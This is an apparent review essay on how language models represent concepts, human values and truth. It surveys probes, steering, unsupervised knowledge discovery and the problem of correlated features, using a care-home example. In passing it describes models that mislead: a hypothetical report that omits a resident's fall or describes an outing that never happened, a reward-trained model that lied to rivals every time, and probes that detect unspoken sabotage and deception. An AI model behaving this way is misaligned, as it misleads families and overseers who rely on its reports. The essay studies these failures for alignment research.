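Almost all of these networks were trained on things people made. Language models were trained on much of the same text, which could explain why they are similar. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do. This could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

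The convergence shows that networks can learn concepts that can be translated between them, even when their random starting settings and some aspects of their design differ. It also suggests that an AI trained first on human text will start with broad categories close to ours. That would be useful, because researchers could try to locate those concepts before the AI learns much that we don't know.

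An AI that has learned human concepts may not keep using them. To surpass human knowledge, it will have to learn from sources other than our writing, such as its own experiments. It might add new concepts and keep the old ones, or it might find concepts that predict better and use ours only to talk to us. The translation theorem doesn't settle which will happen, because it covers only minds that assign the same probabilities, and an AI that knows much more than we do will often assign different ones.

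Networks trained on images come closer to a test, because their data aren't made of words, although people still chose what to photograph. These networks broadly agree with language models but differ on details, which is consistent with a future in which an advanced AI recognizes most of our categories but draws their boundaries differently.

A stronger test would use networks that were trained without human text and already predict better than experts in some subject, such as the behaviour of a complicated physical system. Researchers could check whether the experts' concepts are still present in the networks, and whether those concepts become easier or harder to find as the networks improve. If Huh and colleagues are right, different networks should become more alike as they improve, but they could still converge on concepts that the experts don't have.

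## What do language models represent about human values?

Concepts such as "car" and "vehicle" are at most inputs to human values. Researchers have also looked for the values themselves in language models' answers, activations and actions. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

Suppose a care home uses a language model to write its monthly reports to families. If the manager asks the model whether a family should be told about a resident's fall, it will probably say yes. An engineer who inspects its activations might also find a feature that is active whenever honesty is relevant. But the model might still leave the fall out of its report. It might have learned the right answer from discussions of honesty in its training text, while its honesty feature has little influence on the reports it writes.

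### Answering moral questions

Early studies gave models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) used one based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral intuitions to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models' scores were fairly stable from one conversation to another. But deliberately chosen prompts could change them, and the change carried over to a donation task, where models told to prioritize avoiding harm donated 39% less than models told to prioritize loyalty.

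*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, five American and five Chinese, with 47 people in the United States. The people and models filled in a standard questionnaire about the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, security, tradition and power. They then chose between four actions in everyday situations taken from Reddit, where each action expressed a different value. The average model and the average person ranked the values in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the choices.

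These correlations compare ten averages, one for each value, so they are weak evidence about any particular person. Some pairs of participants had almost the same priorities, with a correlation of 0.98, while others had nearly opposite ones, at −0.79. Every pair of models made almost identical choices, with correlations of at least 0.99.

### Finding values in activations

To look for a value inside a model, researchers often collect texts that involve it and texts that don't, and average the activations for each set. The difference gives a direction:

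v = (average activations with the value) − (average activations without it)

If the direction is right, texts that involve the value more lie further along it.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found directions for the five moral foundations in seven pretrained models and seven fine-tuned versions of them. They built the directions from about 200 short scenarios per foundation and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In every pretrained model, all five directions separated posts about their foundation from a baseline of ordinary social conventions, so the models had learned something about these distinctions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning strengthened some of the directions and weakened others. For example, it strengthened the care direction in one Llama model but weakened all five directions in one Qwen model.

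The separation was modest, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, even the strongest direction would pick out the right post from a random pair only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A model may well represent sanctity better than this, since a single direction is a crude way to read a concept. But these results don't show that researchers have found a precise measure of each moral concern.

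In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model represents the values it shows on its own in the same way as the values it shows when instructed. A model answered 26,334 real user queries related to Schwartz's values, once without special instructions and once after a prompt telling it to hold a certain value. Another language model then marked which answers expressed the value, and Han and colleagues computed a direction for each condition.

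The two directions for a value partly overlapped. Han and colleagues took the shared part for each of the ten values and plotted the results in two dimensions, which preserved 72.5% of the variation. In Schwartz's theory, the values form a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism side by side and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. The plot resembled this circle, most clearly when they sorted the ten values into Schwartz's four broad groups. This suggests that the model has learned how values relate in people. But the training text presumably includes many accounts of Schwartz's theory, so the model could have learned some of the arrangement from those accounts.

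Neurons specific to the unprompted direction for achievement responded to situations, such as someone working on a personal project or overcoming a setback, while neurons specific to prompted values responded more to keywords and definitions. The prompted directions for all ten values also shared a component that seems to have little to do with values. It made the model more willing to follow instructions of any kind, including harmful ones. A researcher who looks for benevolence by telling a model to be benevolent will therefore also find some obedience.

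### From representation to choice

Researchers can test whether a representation affects a model's behavior by adding the corresponding direction to the model's activations, which is called steering. Yu and colleagues found that steering with a moral foundation's direction changed the model's answers in the expected way in 68 of 70 cases. But these were answers to a moral questionnaire, and questionnaires are a poor guide to choices.

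In Huang and colleagues' study, the values that models expressed on the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices. The correlation for people was 0.41, so the gap isn't unique to models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in 4,941 scenarios between the values that models stated and the dialogue they then wrote. The gap persisted when the models reasoned explicitly about their values before writing the dialogue. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than correcting the reasoning.

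Models also give unreliable reports of why they made a choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients would keep taking them. They estimated how much weight a model gave each attribute from its choices on 400 such problems. The weights predicted 80.4% of its choices on new problems. But the attribute the model named as most important had the most influence, according to the weights, only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch could come from errors in the estimated weights. Even so, asking a model what it values doesn't seem to be a reliable way to find out what drives its choices.

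### Reading which value takes priority

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tried to read from a model's activations which of two conflicting values its reply would favor. They wrote 379 requests covering sixteen pairs from a list of ten values, and usually included an instruction saying which value should come first. In one request, a user who has never been to a cousin's café wants a five-star review of it, so the model has to choose between honesty and helpfulness. The language model Kimi K2.6 then scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value.

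In the simplest version of their method, each value i has a fixed loading λ_i, and each request and reply has a single number z, read from the activations. The predicted margin by which value i beats value j is

m_ij = (λ_i − λ_j) z

Since the loadings can come from other pairs, the formula also makes predictions for unlabelled pairs. Che and Wu took two replies, one favouring each value, and checked how often the formula gave the right one a higher score. Across five models, the average was between 0.69 and 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

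For three of the pairs, they also used labels from the pair itself and predicted the outcome before the model had written anything. Predictions from the activations scored 0.79 to 0.88, compared with about 0.7 for a classifier that saw only the text. Without the instruction about priorities, the activations still gave scores of 0.73 to 0.79, but the text was almost useless for prediction. So the activations contain information about what a model is about to do that a simple reading of the request doesn't provide.

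The method worked best when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy. It was weaker for conflicts between two protective values, such as honesty and privacy, and in some models a version fitted to fewer pairs ranked those two in the wrong order. Che and Wu think the number z mostly captures a broad contrast between these protective values and giving users what they want. Most of the signal remained after they removed a direction for refusal, so z doesn't merely indicate that the model will refuse.

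The work of Che and Wu comes closer than the other studies to locating the way a model weighs values against each other, the part that Wentworth thought less likely to be a natural abstraction. But they predict how the model will resolve a conflict between values, often under an instruction that they could reverse. A measure of how people would want the conflict resolved would have to stay the same when the instruction changed.

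### How training on one value changes the others

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models to change their values and measured the side effects. They began with 211 behaviours that other researchers extracted from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants its Claude models to behave. After removing duplicates and behaviours that were vague or hard to test in a single exchange, they had 66 "values". Some are moral in the ordinary sense, such as being considerate towards third parties or refusing to help anyone escape constitutional limits on power. Many others are about being a good assistant, such as avoiding padding or fixing only the bug the user asked about.

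Liu and colleagues trained copies of four pretrained models, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, each copy on one of 66 values. For every value, they trained copies on 5,000 example answers that followed it. For 49 of the values, they also trained copies on 4,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one that fitted the value better.

To test the results, they needed situations in which values conflict. The 66 values form 2,145 pairs. They dropped pairs with very similar descriptions, had a language model write 20 scenarios for each of the remaining 2,029, and kept 11,188 after checking their quality. In one scenario, the first frost is coming and a user demands a clear yes or no on whether to prune some roses. A confident answer would please the user but hide how much the right choice depends on local conditions.

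A language model scored how well each trained copy's actions fitted the values at stake. Let a be the original model's average score on value v₂, from 0 to 1, and let a′ be its score after training on another value, v₁. The generalization score is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on admitting uncertainty. If training it to give honest feedback raises this to 0.8, it has gained half of the possible improvement, so G is 0.5. If training it to be concise instead lowers the score to 0.3, it has lost half of its original score, so G is −0.5. G averaged between 0.26 and 0.42 on the value that a copy was trained on. Effects on other values were common but smaller on average.

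Liu and colleagues then tested whether they could predict these effects before training. They represented each value in several ways, measured how similar each pair of representations was, and compared the similarities with G. Representations based on the values' written descriptions gave a rank correlation of only 0.05. The best methods based on a model's activations as it gave answers for and against each value reached 0.45. The highest possible score was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but training effects often aren't.

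The predictions are rough, since a rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. The failure of the descriptions matters more for the pointers problem, because developers choose values in words, and in this experiment the words were almost useless for predicting which other behaviours would change. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier case in which training models to be warmer also made them less accurate and more inclined to flatter, which a person asking for warmth is unlikely to have meant.

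The activations also helped to predict how well a model would keep to a combination of values. Liu and colleagues trained one model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a reply that violated the set. Models were more likely to return to their values when the activations for the six were similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no clear effect.

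### A space shared by models

The similarities between values were much the same in every model. Liu and colleagues compared the full tables of similarities across models and training methods and found an average correlation of 0.84, with a minimum of 0.75. The tables of G had an average correlation of 0.76. Liu and colleagues call this initial evidence for a shared space of values, and the results fit the wider finding that different networks form similar concepts.

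Some of the agreement probably arises because one language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, wrote the scenarios, scored the behaviour, labelled the pairs of answers and generated the example answers. If it misrepresented what respecting someone's autonomy involves, all four models would have learned the same error and been scored highly for it.

Different models trained by the same method had very similar tables of G, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. Tables for the same model trained by different methods on different data had correlations of only 0.60 to 0.69. So the side effects of a value depend at least as much on how developers teach it as on which of these models they teach. The agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence for a shared space, though one may still exist.

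A shared space would still be useful, because if models relate behaviours in similar ways, developers could look for harmful side effects in a small model before training a large one. But it wouldn't show that people relate those behaviours in the same ways, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare the space with human judgments. When they applied their method to 266 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, it produced four groups, concerned with supportive relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. These groups would describe a conscientious employee fairly well, but they leave out much of what people want from life.

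### One concept or many

Philosophers disagree about whether everything valuable is valuable for a single reason, such as happiness, or whether there are several separate kinds of value. Researchers have a similar disagreement about what models represent. Yu and colleagues take their five separable directions as evidence that morality has several foundations rather than one underlying concern with harm.

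This result comes partly from their method. For some of their directions, they subtracted the average activations for the other foundations, which removes whatever all the foundations share. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared moral sentences with neutral ones instead, which leaves the shared part in place. He trained six probes (small classifiers that read a feature from a network's activations), one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty. The similarity between the probes' directions averaged 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral topics.

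We can turn this into a rough picture. Suppose each direction consists of a shared part s and a part of its own, where the separate parts are unrelated and equally large. The similarity between two directions is then the shared part's portion of the squared length:

0.26 = |s|² / (|s|² + |own part|²)

So about a quarter of each direction is common to all six, and the rest is specific to that foundation or noise. There may be a lot of noise, since each probe was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences. The common part might represent emotional intensity rather than morality, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges.

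He also looked at dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for a dilemma between care and authority was partly a combination of the directions for care and for authority, but most of it was specific to the conflict. Finding the direction for every moral foundation would therefore not be enough to show how the model represents conflicts between them.

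Models can also conflate moral value with other kinds of value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models and people to rate sentences for morality and, separately, for grammar. The models' moral ratings closely matched people's, with correlations as high as 0.98. But many open models rated grammatical sentences as less grammatical when the sentences described something immoral. On a scale from −10 to 10, one model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 for grammar. It gave another grammatical sentence, about paying for clean water, 9.29.

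Price estimates showed the same effect, this time in some closed models too. The models gave a watch a lower price if it appeared in a sentence about someone doing harm. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in the activations, the ratings for grammar and price became more accurate. So these models seem to have something like a general sense of "good" that affects unrelated judgments. This would be a poor match for what humans value, because people can easily recognize that a confession to a crime is well written.

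The studies suggest that language models represent human values as a collection of overlapping traits with a common component whose meaning is unclear. This isn't strong evidence against a single concept of human values, because nobody in these studies looked for one directly. Training six probes produces six directions even if the network also represents a single concept.

### Whose values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define "values". The papers generally use people's preferences between two answers as a substitute. Smart and colleagues also worry that researchers are replacing human raters with language models, which leaves people fewer ways to object to the systems' values. This worry applies to much of the research on how models represent values, because language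 models wrote the test materials, judged the answers or did both in most of these studies. Yu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues did, however, check their directions against human judgments.

Training text over-represents some people. Yu and colleagues point out that mostly English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Huang and colleagues' Chinese and American models made almost the same choices, so a different country of origin evidently doesn't remove the skew. The ten models favoured self-direction, universalism and benevolence on the questionnaire and gave little weight to tradition and power. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used a much larger international survey and also concluded that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values. The same model can also express different values when asked the same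 question repeatedly.

This uniformity is in the values models express, but they may represent a wider range. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models which action best expressed it, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held the value. So if the family of the man in the care home cared most about religious tradition, a model could probably recognize which of several care plans respected it, even if the model itself would choose the plan that gave him the most independence.

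## Which of many correlated features is the intended one?

A language model that can tell which care plan a resident's religious family would want can probably also tell which plan the resident would ask for and which one a reviewer would praise. In most situations a developer tests, any of these concepts could be mistaken for "what is good for the resident". They are correlated features, which agree on nearly all the available data but differ elsewhere. Someone who finds such a feature in a network, or trains a network to act on one, still has to establish which one it is.

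### Five candidates

Consider five concepts that a model trained on human text probably has, applied to the man in the care home. One is what is good for him. Another is what he says is good, and a third is what he would endorse on reflection, if he knew more and thought for longer. Then there is what the raters who grade the model's answers approve of, and what a decent character in a story would do. All five tell the model to bring him his medicine on time and not to steal from him. But every pair comes apart somewhere:

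| Candidates | A case that separates them |
|---|---|
| Good for him / what he says | He says he feels fine and refuses a doctor, but he has an infection |
| Good for him / endorsed on reflection | After careful thought he would give his savings to his niece, though spending them on physiotherapy would do him more good |
| Good for him / approved by raters | The monthly report describes an enjoyable outing that never took place |
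| Good for him / decent character | A devoted nurse in a novel would sit with him all night, but he would sleep better alone |
| What he says / endorsed on reflection | He asks for cigarettes, but on reflection he would want help to quit |
| What he says / approved by raters | He asks for his prognosis in blunt figures, and raters prefer a gentle answer that leaves them out |
| What he says / decent character | He tells the staff not to contact an old friend he quarrelled with, and in a story the kind nurse would write to the friend anyway |
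| Endorsed on reflection / approved by raters | He would choose an unfamiliar treatment once he understood it, but raters with a minute to spare prefer the usual one |
| Endorsed on reflection / decent character | He would choose to stop treatment, while the hero of a film would never give up on him |
| Approved by raters / decent character | Nobody knows why he fell, and raters prefer a confident explanation, but an honest character would admit not knowing |

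People could dispute some of these cases. Someone who thinks a person's good is whatever he would want on reflection will deny that the savings case separates the two. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that some of the agreement among alignment researchers about following "human preferences" is merely verbal, because the phrase is flexible and researchers often leave its meaning to intuition. Two developers could both promise to align a model with human values while aiming at different entries in the table.

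### Too many natural concepts

Wentworth hoped that people and AIs would share a natural concept of human values, which training could then pick out. This fails if no such concept exists, and Steiner argues that it also runs into trouble if there are too many. People have several ways of talking about one another, which they use in different contexts, and more than one of these includes something called "human values". If one of these concepts is natural, it seems just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they may even shade into each other. The structure of the world would then narrow down the target most of the way, but developers would need careful examples and high standards to single out the concept they intended.

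*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* argues that some concepts are more natural than others, meaning that efficient learning methods favour them more strongly and that they are simpler to locate in the resulting models of the world. AIs should therefore mostly use the most natural concept in each cluster. The essay defines "ideal values" as the values we would be happy for a powerful system to optimize if we were fully informed. It tentatively suggests that the most natural concept is a smaller one, a minimal model of what different accounts of those values have in common.

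A commenter objected that this seems to concede the problem, since the AI would learn something other than the values we want. The reply in the discussion was that the minimal model would be safe to optimize, but nobody gave an argument for this. How natural each concept is may well help predict which one a network will use, but this helps developers only if the most natural concept is also the one they want. "What people approve of" could easily be more natural than "what is good for people", because a model needs the first concept to predict almost every conversation.

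A minimal model also doesn't settle the ten cases above, where the two candidates conflict. An AI could be cautious and act only when all the candidates agree, like Wentworth's committee of utility functions. It would then never send the family a false report, but it couldn't decide whether to bring the man his cigarettes.

Steiner goes further and doubts that there is a single correct target. One reason is that several models can fit a person equally well. *The AI is the model* gives another, using the example of Charlie wanting to go to the gym. An AI that predicts the world in great detail has no single state for this desire. It needs an abstract concept of Charlie, and also of "go" and "gym", because the desire refers to them. Steiner compares this to a tick's perceived world, which consists largely of things to climb on and warm mammals. A utility function over every possible history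 of the world would be too big to build, so the AI would have to keep consulting its whole model of Charlie's world as it plans. On this view, a developer who searches a network for one "human values" object is looking for something that involves nearly the entire system.

Wentworth replied with the example of a robot whose builder hard-codes its utility function. An engineer could describe the robot as a circuit or as a program and attribute different goals to it under each description, but "the function the builder put in" still refers to one thing. So having many possible descriptions doesn't by itself make the target ambiguous. The comparison is weaker for people, because nobody put their values in and there is no original to check against. Even if Steiner is right, though, some candidates are still wrong. Under any reasonable model of the man in the care home, he doesn't want his sister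 to read about an outing that never happened.

### What the labels favour

Choosing the candidate that best fits the training data could select the wrong one. Suppose V is the intended concept, R is "looks good to a hurried rater", and developers have 10,000 labelled cases. V and R agree on 9,800 of them, and the labels match both in those cases. In the other 200, the labels match R 140 times and V 60 times. R therefore fits 99.4% of the labels, and V fits 98.6%.

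Suppose the learner assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε. Every label that follows R rather than V then makes R more likely by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε, and every label that follows V does the reverse. The total evidence for R, in bits, is

(140 − 60) × log₂((1 − ε)/ε)

The labels favor R over V by about 530 bits if the learner assumes that 1% of them are wrong, and by 160 bits if it assumes 20%. The learner picks V only if its prior favors V by more than that, for instance because V's description is over 530 bits shorter, which is roughly the length of a sentence. Assuming more errors weakens the evidence for R, as with Wentworth's noisy labels, but never reverses it. Another 10,000 labels from the same raters would double the evidence for R.

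Better labels on the disputed cases would help much more. If careful people reviewed the 140 cases where the labels follow R and corrected just over 40 of them, the evidence would favour V at any assumed error rate below 50%. If they instead labelled randomly chosen new cases, they would need more than 4,000 to have the same effect, because only one in fifty would be disputed. But to review only the disputed cases, they would first have to know which cases are disputed.

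A more capable learner could predict the labels better than either rule by learning that the labels match R in 70% of the cases where R and V differ. It would need about 176 bits to encode the labels in those cases, compared with about 400 for R alone at an assumed error rate of 1%. But this predictor has to contain both R and V, and nothing in it identifies V as the goal and R as the raters' mistake.

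Real networks may not even learn both R and V. In *Take 5*, Steiner points to an effect called gradient starvation. Once a network has learned one feature that solves its task, learning a second doesn't improve its score, so training doesn't push it to do so. If it learns R first, and R works, it may never use V.

### Searching for truth without labels

One way to avoid misleading labels is to use none. Researchers have tried this mainly with truth. Truth makes a good test case because they can check the answers, and because a network that represents what is true probably also represents what various people believe.

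The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed as a way to find out what a model knows when its output is unreliable. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and produces two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". It runs both through the model and subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves don't matter. A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻). Nobody tells the probe the right answers. Training only minimizes

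[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues preceded each question with others that had been answered wrongly, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

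Burns and colleagues expected the method to find truth because few other features in a language model should have this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can have it. For example, h(q) could be 1 when question q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q), the two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are 0. The formula therefore can't distinguish truth from whether the number of letters is even, and what the probe learns depends on which feature is easiest to find in the activations.

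Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then looked for probes that identified whether each review was positive. The probes did no better than chance at this, and many sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In another, Alice always misclassified companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of the probes repeated her mistakes while classifying everything else correctly. Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the networks did contain the right information.

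Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe in the second experiment may have tracked only whether two words matched, rather than what Alice thinks. They still expect the problem to affect better methods. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so the human simulator problem extends to many possible humans.

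Later methods have had similar trouble. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a consistent set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. To show the method's limits, the researchers invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The researchers had expected this, since nothing in the question indicated this preference. But many people have tastes and commitments that a model wouldn't guess from the word "better".

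Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods, including some that train on easy labelled questions and are meant to generalize to hard ones. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Almost every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the question in the prompt was whether the statements were factually correct.

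They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores, but every method gave them scores about as confident as those for the maths. If Steiner is right that some questions about values have no single answer, methods like these would hide that. Averaging many probes, or combining unlabelled data with easy labelled examples, helped only in some cases.

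### Probes trained on labels

A probe trained directly on known right answers may still learn a correlated feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that accurate probes for a concept often rely heavily on things that accompany the concept. To judge a probe for truth, researchers usually report how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

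In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the other four. But such probes scored only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the user had asked the model to speak as a dishonest person and so expected false statements. A probe trained on all the situations together did well on every one, so a general feature exists, but most training sets don't single it out.

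It isn't obvious that this general feature is truth. A probe trained on facts also separated honest testimony from less ethical behaviour, so it may partly track what people find acceptable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes transfer well in capable models, but acknowledged that they probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), however, found that probes mostly fail on tasks unlike the ones they were trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on a model's early layers were almost perfect on simple statements, but when the statements contained "not", they almost always ranked false ones above true ones. Probes on the middle layers didn't have this problem.

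Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a model learns a secret digit, 0 or 1, and should tell it to an ally but tell a rival the other digit. With allies, the true digit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets identical labels whether the researcher meant it to find the truth or the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's scores for truth and for the required answer must add up to 1.

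One model, trained with rewards, lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on its conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals, because it was tracking something very close to the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score was not a sign that the model had hidden or lost the truth. In a different model, two probes scored perfectly with allies but 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals, so no amount of testing on allies could have shown which one to trust.

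The game is very simple, and the prompt states the secret, so the successful probe may just be reading a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. But the argument about labels doesn't depend on these details. In the care home, a model's training data may be like the conversations with allies, because what is good for the residents is usually also what raters approve.

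More varied training data rules out more of the wrong features. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, each labelled by whether it contains a deliberate falsehood. It reports that the probes detect sabotage and deception that models don't put into words. Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which the assistant can answer honestly or dishonestly. This is good evidence that the problem is manageable for lying, where researchers can produce any number of examples with known labels. It is much harder to produce that many correctly labelled examples of what is good for someone.

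### A feature called value

*The Value Axis* (2026) provides a clear example of a feature that could be mistaken for another. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey looked for value in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning how well things are likely to go from here. They wrote 300 conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 from the user. In the first paragraph after the model had worked out the rule, they subtracted the activations before the point where the text satisfied the rule from the activations after that point. The result was a direction in Qwen3-8B's activation space.

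The direction also distinguished correct code from code with errors, and high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. When Jiang and colleagues steered the model towards high value, it backtracked less and explained its code less. When they trained models to prefer a certain word, such as "grapefruit", that word scored highest on the axis in 36% of tests, up from 21%. They conclude that the axis reflects how confident the model is in what it is doing, rather than how desirable the word is. The word test suggests that the axis represents the model's preferences, but steering an option towards high value in the user's message didn't make the model choose it more often.

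Someone looking for a concept of "good" could easily find this direction, because ordinary examples of things going well combine success, approval and good outcomes. A researcher could separate success from goodness by testing the direction on a model that is making excellent progress on a harmful task.

Moral judgments raise a similar question about whose standards a model is using. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) reports 12,000 conversations with two small models. In each, the user mentioned one of twenty professions, discussed its work in neutral terms, and then asked how wrong the model thought an act was, from 0 to 100. The user never expressed a moral view. Killing got very high ratings in nearly every conversation, but GPT-4.1-mini's average rating varied between professions by 36.2 points for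 breaking the law and 36.8 for depriving someone of pleasure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's average rating for breaking the law varied by up to 21.7 points.

If a model is rating how wrong an act is, its answer shouldn't change because the user is a debt collector, unless it assumes that the act takes place at the user's work. The answer should change if the model is predicting how wrong that user would find the act. Some results fit this second description, such as GPT-4.1-mini rating cheating as most wrong when the user was a casino manager, but others fit less well. When the user was a judge, GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law as extremely wrong, but Gemini's ratings were much lower and varied a lot. Both models are small and answered without reasoning first, so stronger models may be more consistent. Still, a developer who tested either model with only one kind of user would not have noticed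 that its ratings depend on more than the act.

### Asking where the candidates disagree

X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a network trained on them may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose training several rules at once and then asking which is right. In their example, all the training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. A network could classify all of them correctly by recognizing either the animal or the background. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to decide between the two rules.

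Their method gives one network several outputs, called heads, and also uses unlabelled photographs of the kind the system will meet later. Every head has to fit the training labels, but training also pushes the heads to give different answers on the unlabelled photographs. It isn't enough for them to disagree, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would be using the same feature. Lee and colleagues instead make the heads' answers as statistically independent as possible, by minimizing

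D(p(y₁, y₂) ‖ p(y₁) p(y₂))

where y₁ and y₂ are two heads' answers and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A person then labels the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most right. When the wrong feature matched the training labels perfectly, this method did better with 4 labels than two ordinary methods of further training did with 128.

Asking about disagreements is a much older idea, and it can be very efficient. If each question eliminates half of the remaining candidates, three questions are enough for the five in the table and ten for a thousand. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the smallest change to the observed situation that would make two equally good models of the data disagree. In the care home, that might be a small edit that makes a report false but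 leaves it just as pleasant to read.

These methods can choose only among the candidates that training produces. Lee and colleagues note that their heads won't diverge if only one rule fits the training data well. That would be a problem in the calculation above, where V fits the labels less well than R. To keep V, developers would have to accept rules that don't match up to 1.4% of the labels, and many useless rules would also qualify. The unlabelled examples also have to include situations where the candidates differ, which is difficult if the important situations haven't happened yet.

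The method also depends on someone answering the questions correctly. Recognizing a cow in the desert is easy, but if one head tracks what is good for the residents and another tracks what raters approve, the two will disagree precisely on the cases that raters get wrong. Hurried raters would answer in favour of R, and the method would then select R more efficiently than ordinary training does. Developers would need better-informed people to answer, but this has the same limit as the trusted operator in ARC's vault.

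### Changing the activations

Steering is another way to test a candidate feature, and Cho and colleagues combined it with test cases designed to separate the candidates. They wrote versions of the same 17 actions with different numbers of grammatical errors, 68 sentences in all, so that people's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated. They also checked that their moral direction matched people's judgments of 464 other scenarios and had no connection with unrelated properties, such as the size of animals. After these checks, they tried removing the direction, which had no reliable effect, so they reversed it.

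A test like this can show that a model uses a direction, but not what the direction means. Steering along the axis that Jiang and colleagues found had strong effects, yet the axis didn't represent what the model treated as desirable. Conversely, the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found was good at identifying true statements, but steering along it made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. Accepting only features with the expected effect on behaviour would have ruled out the direction that tracked truth most widely.

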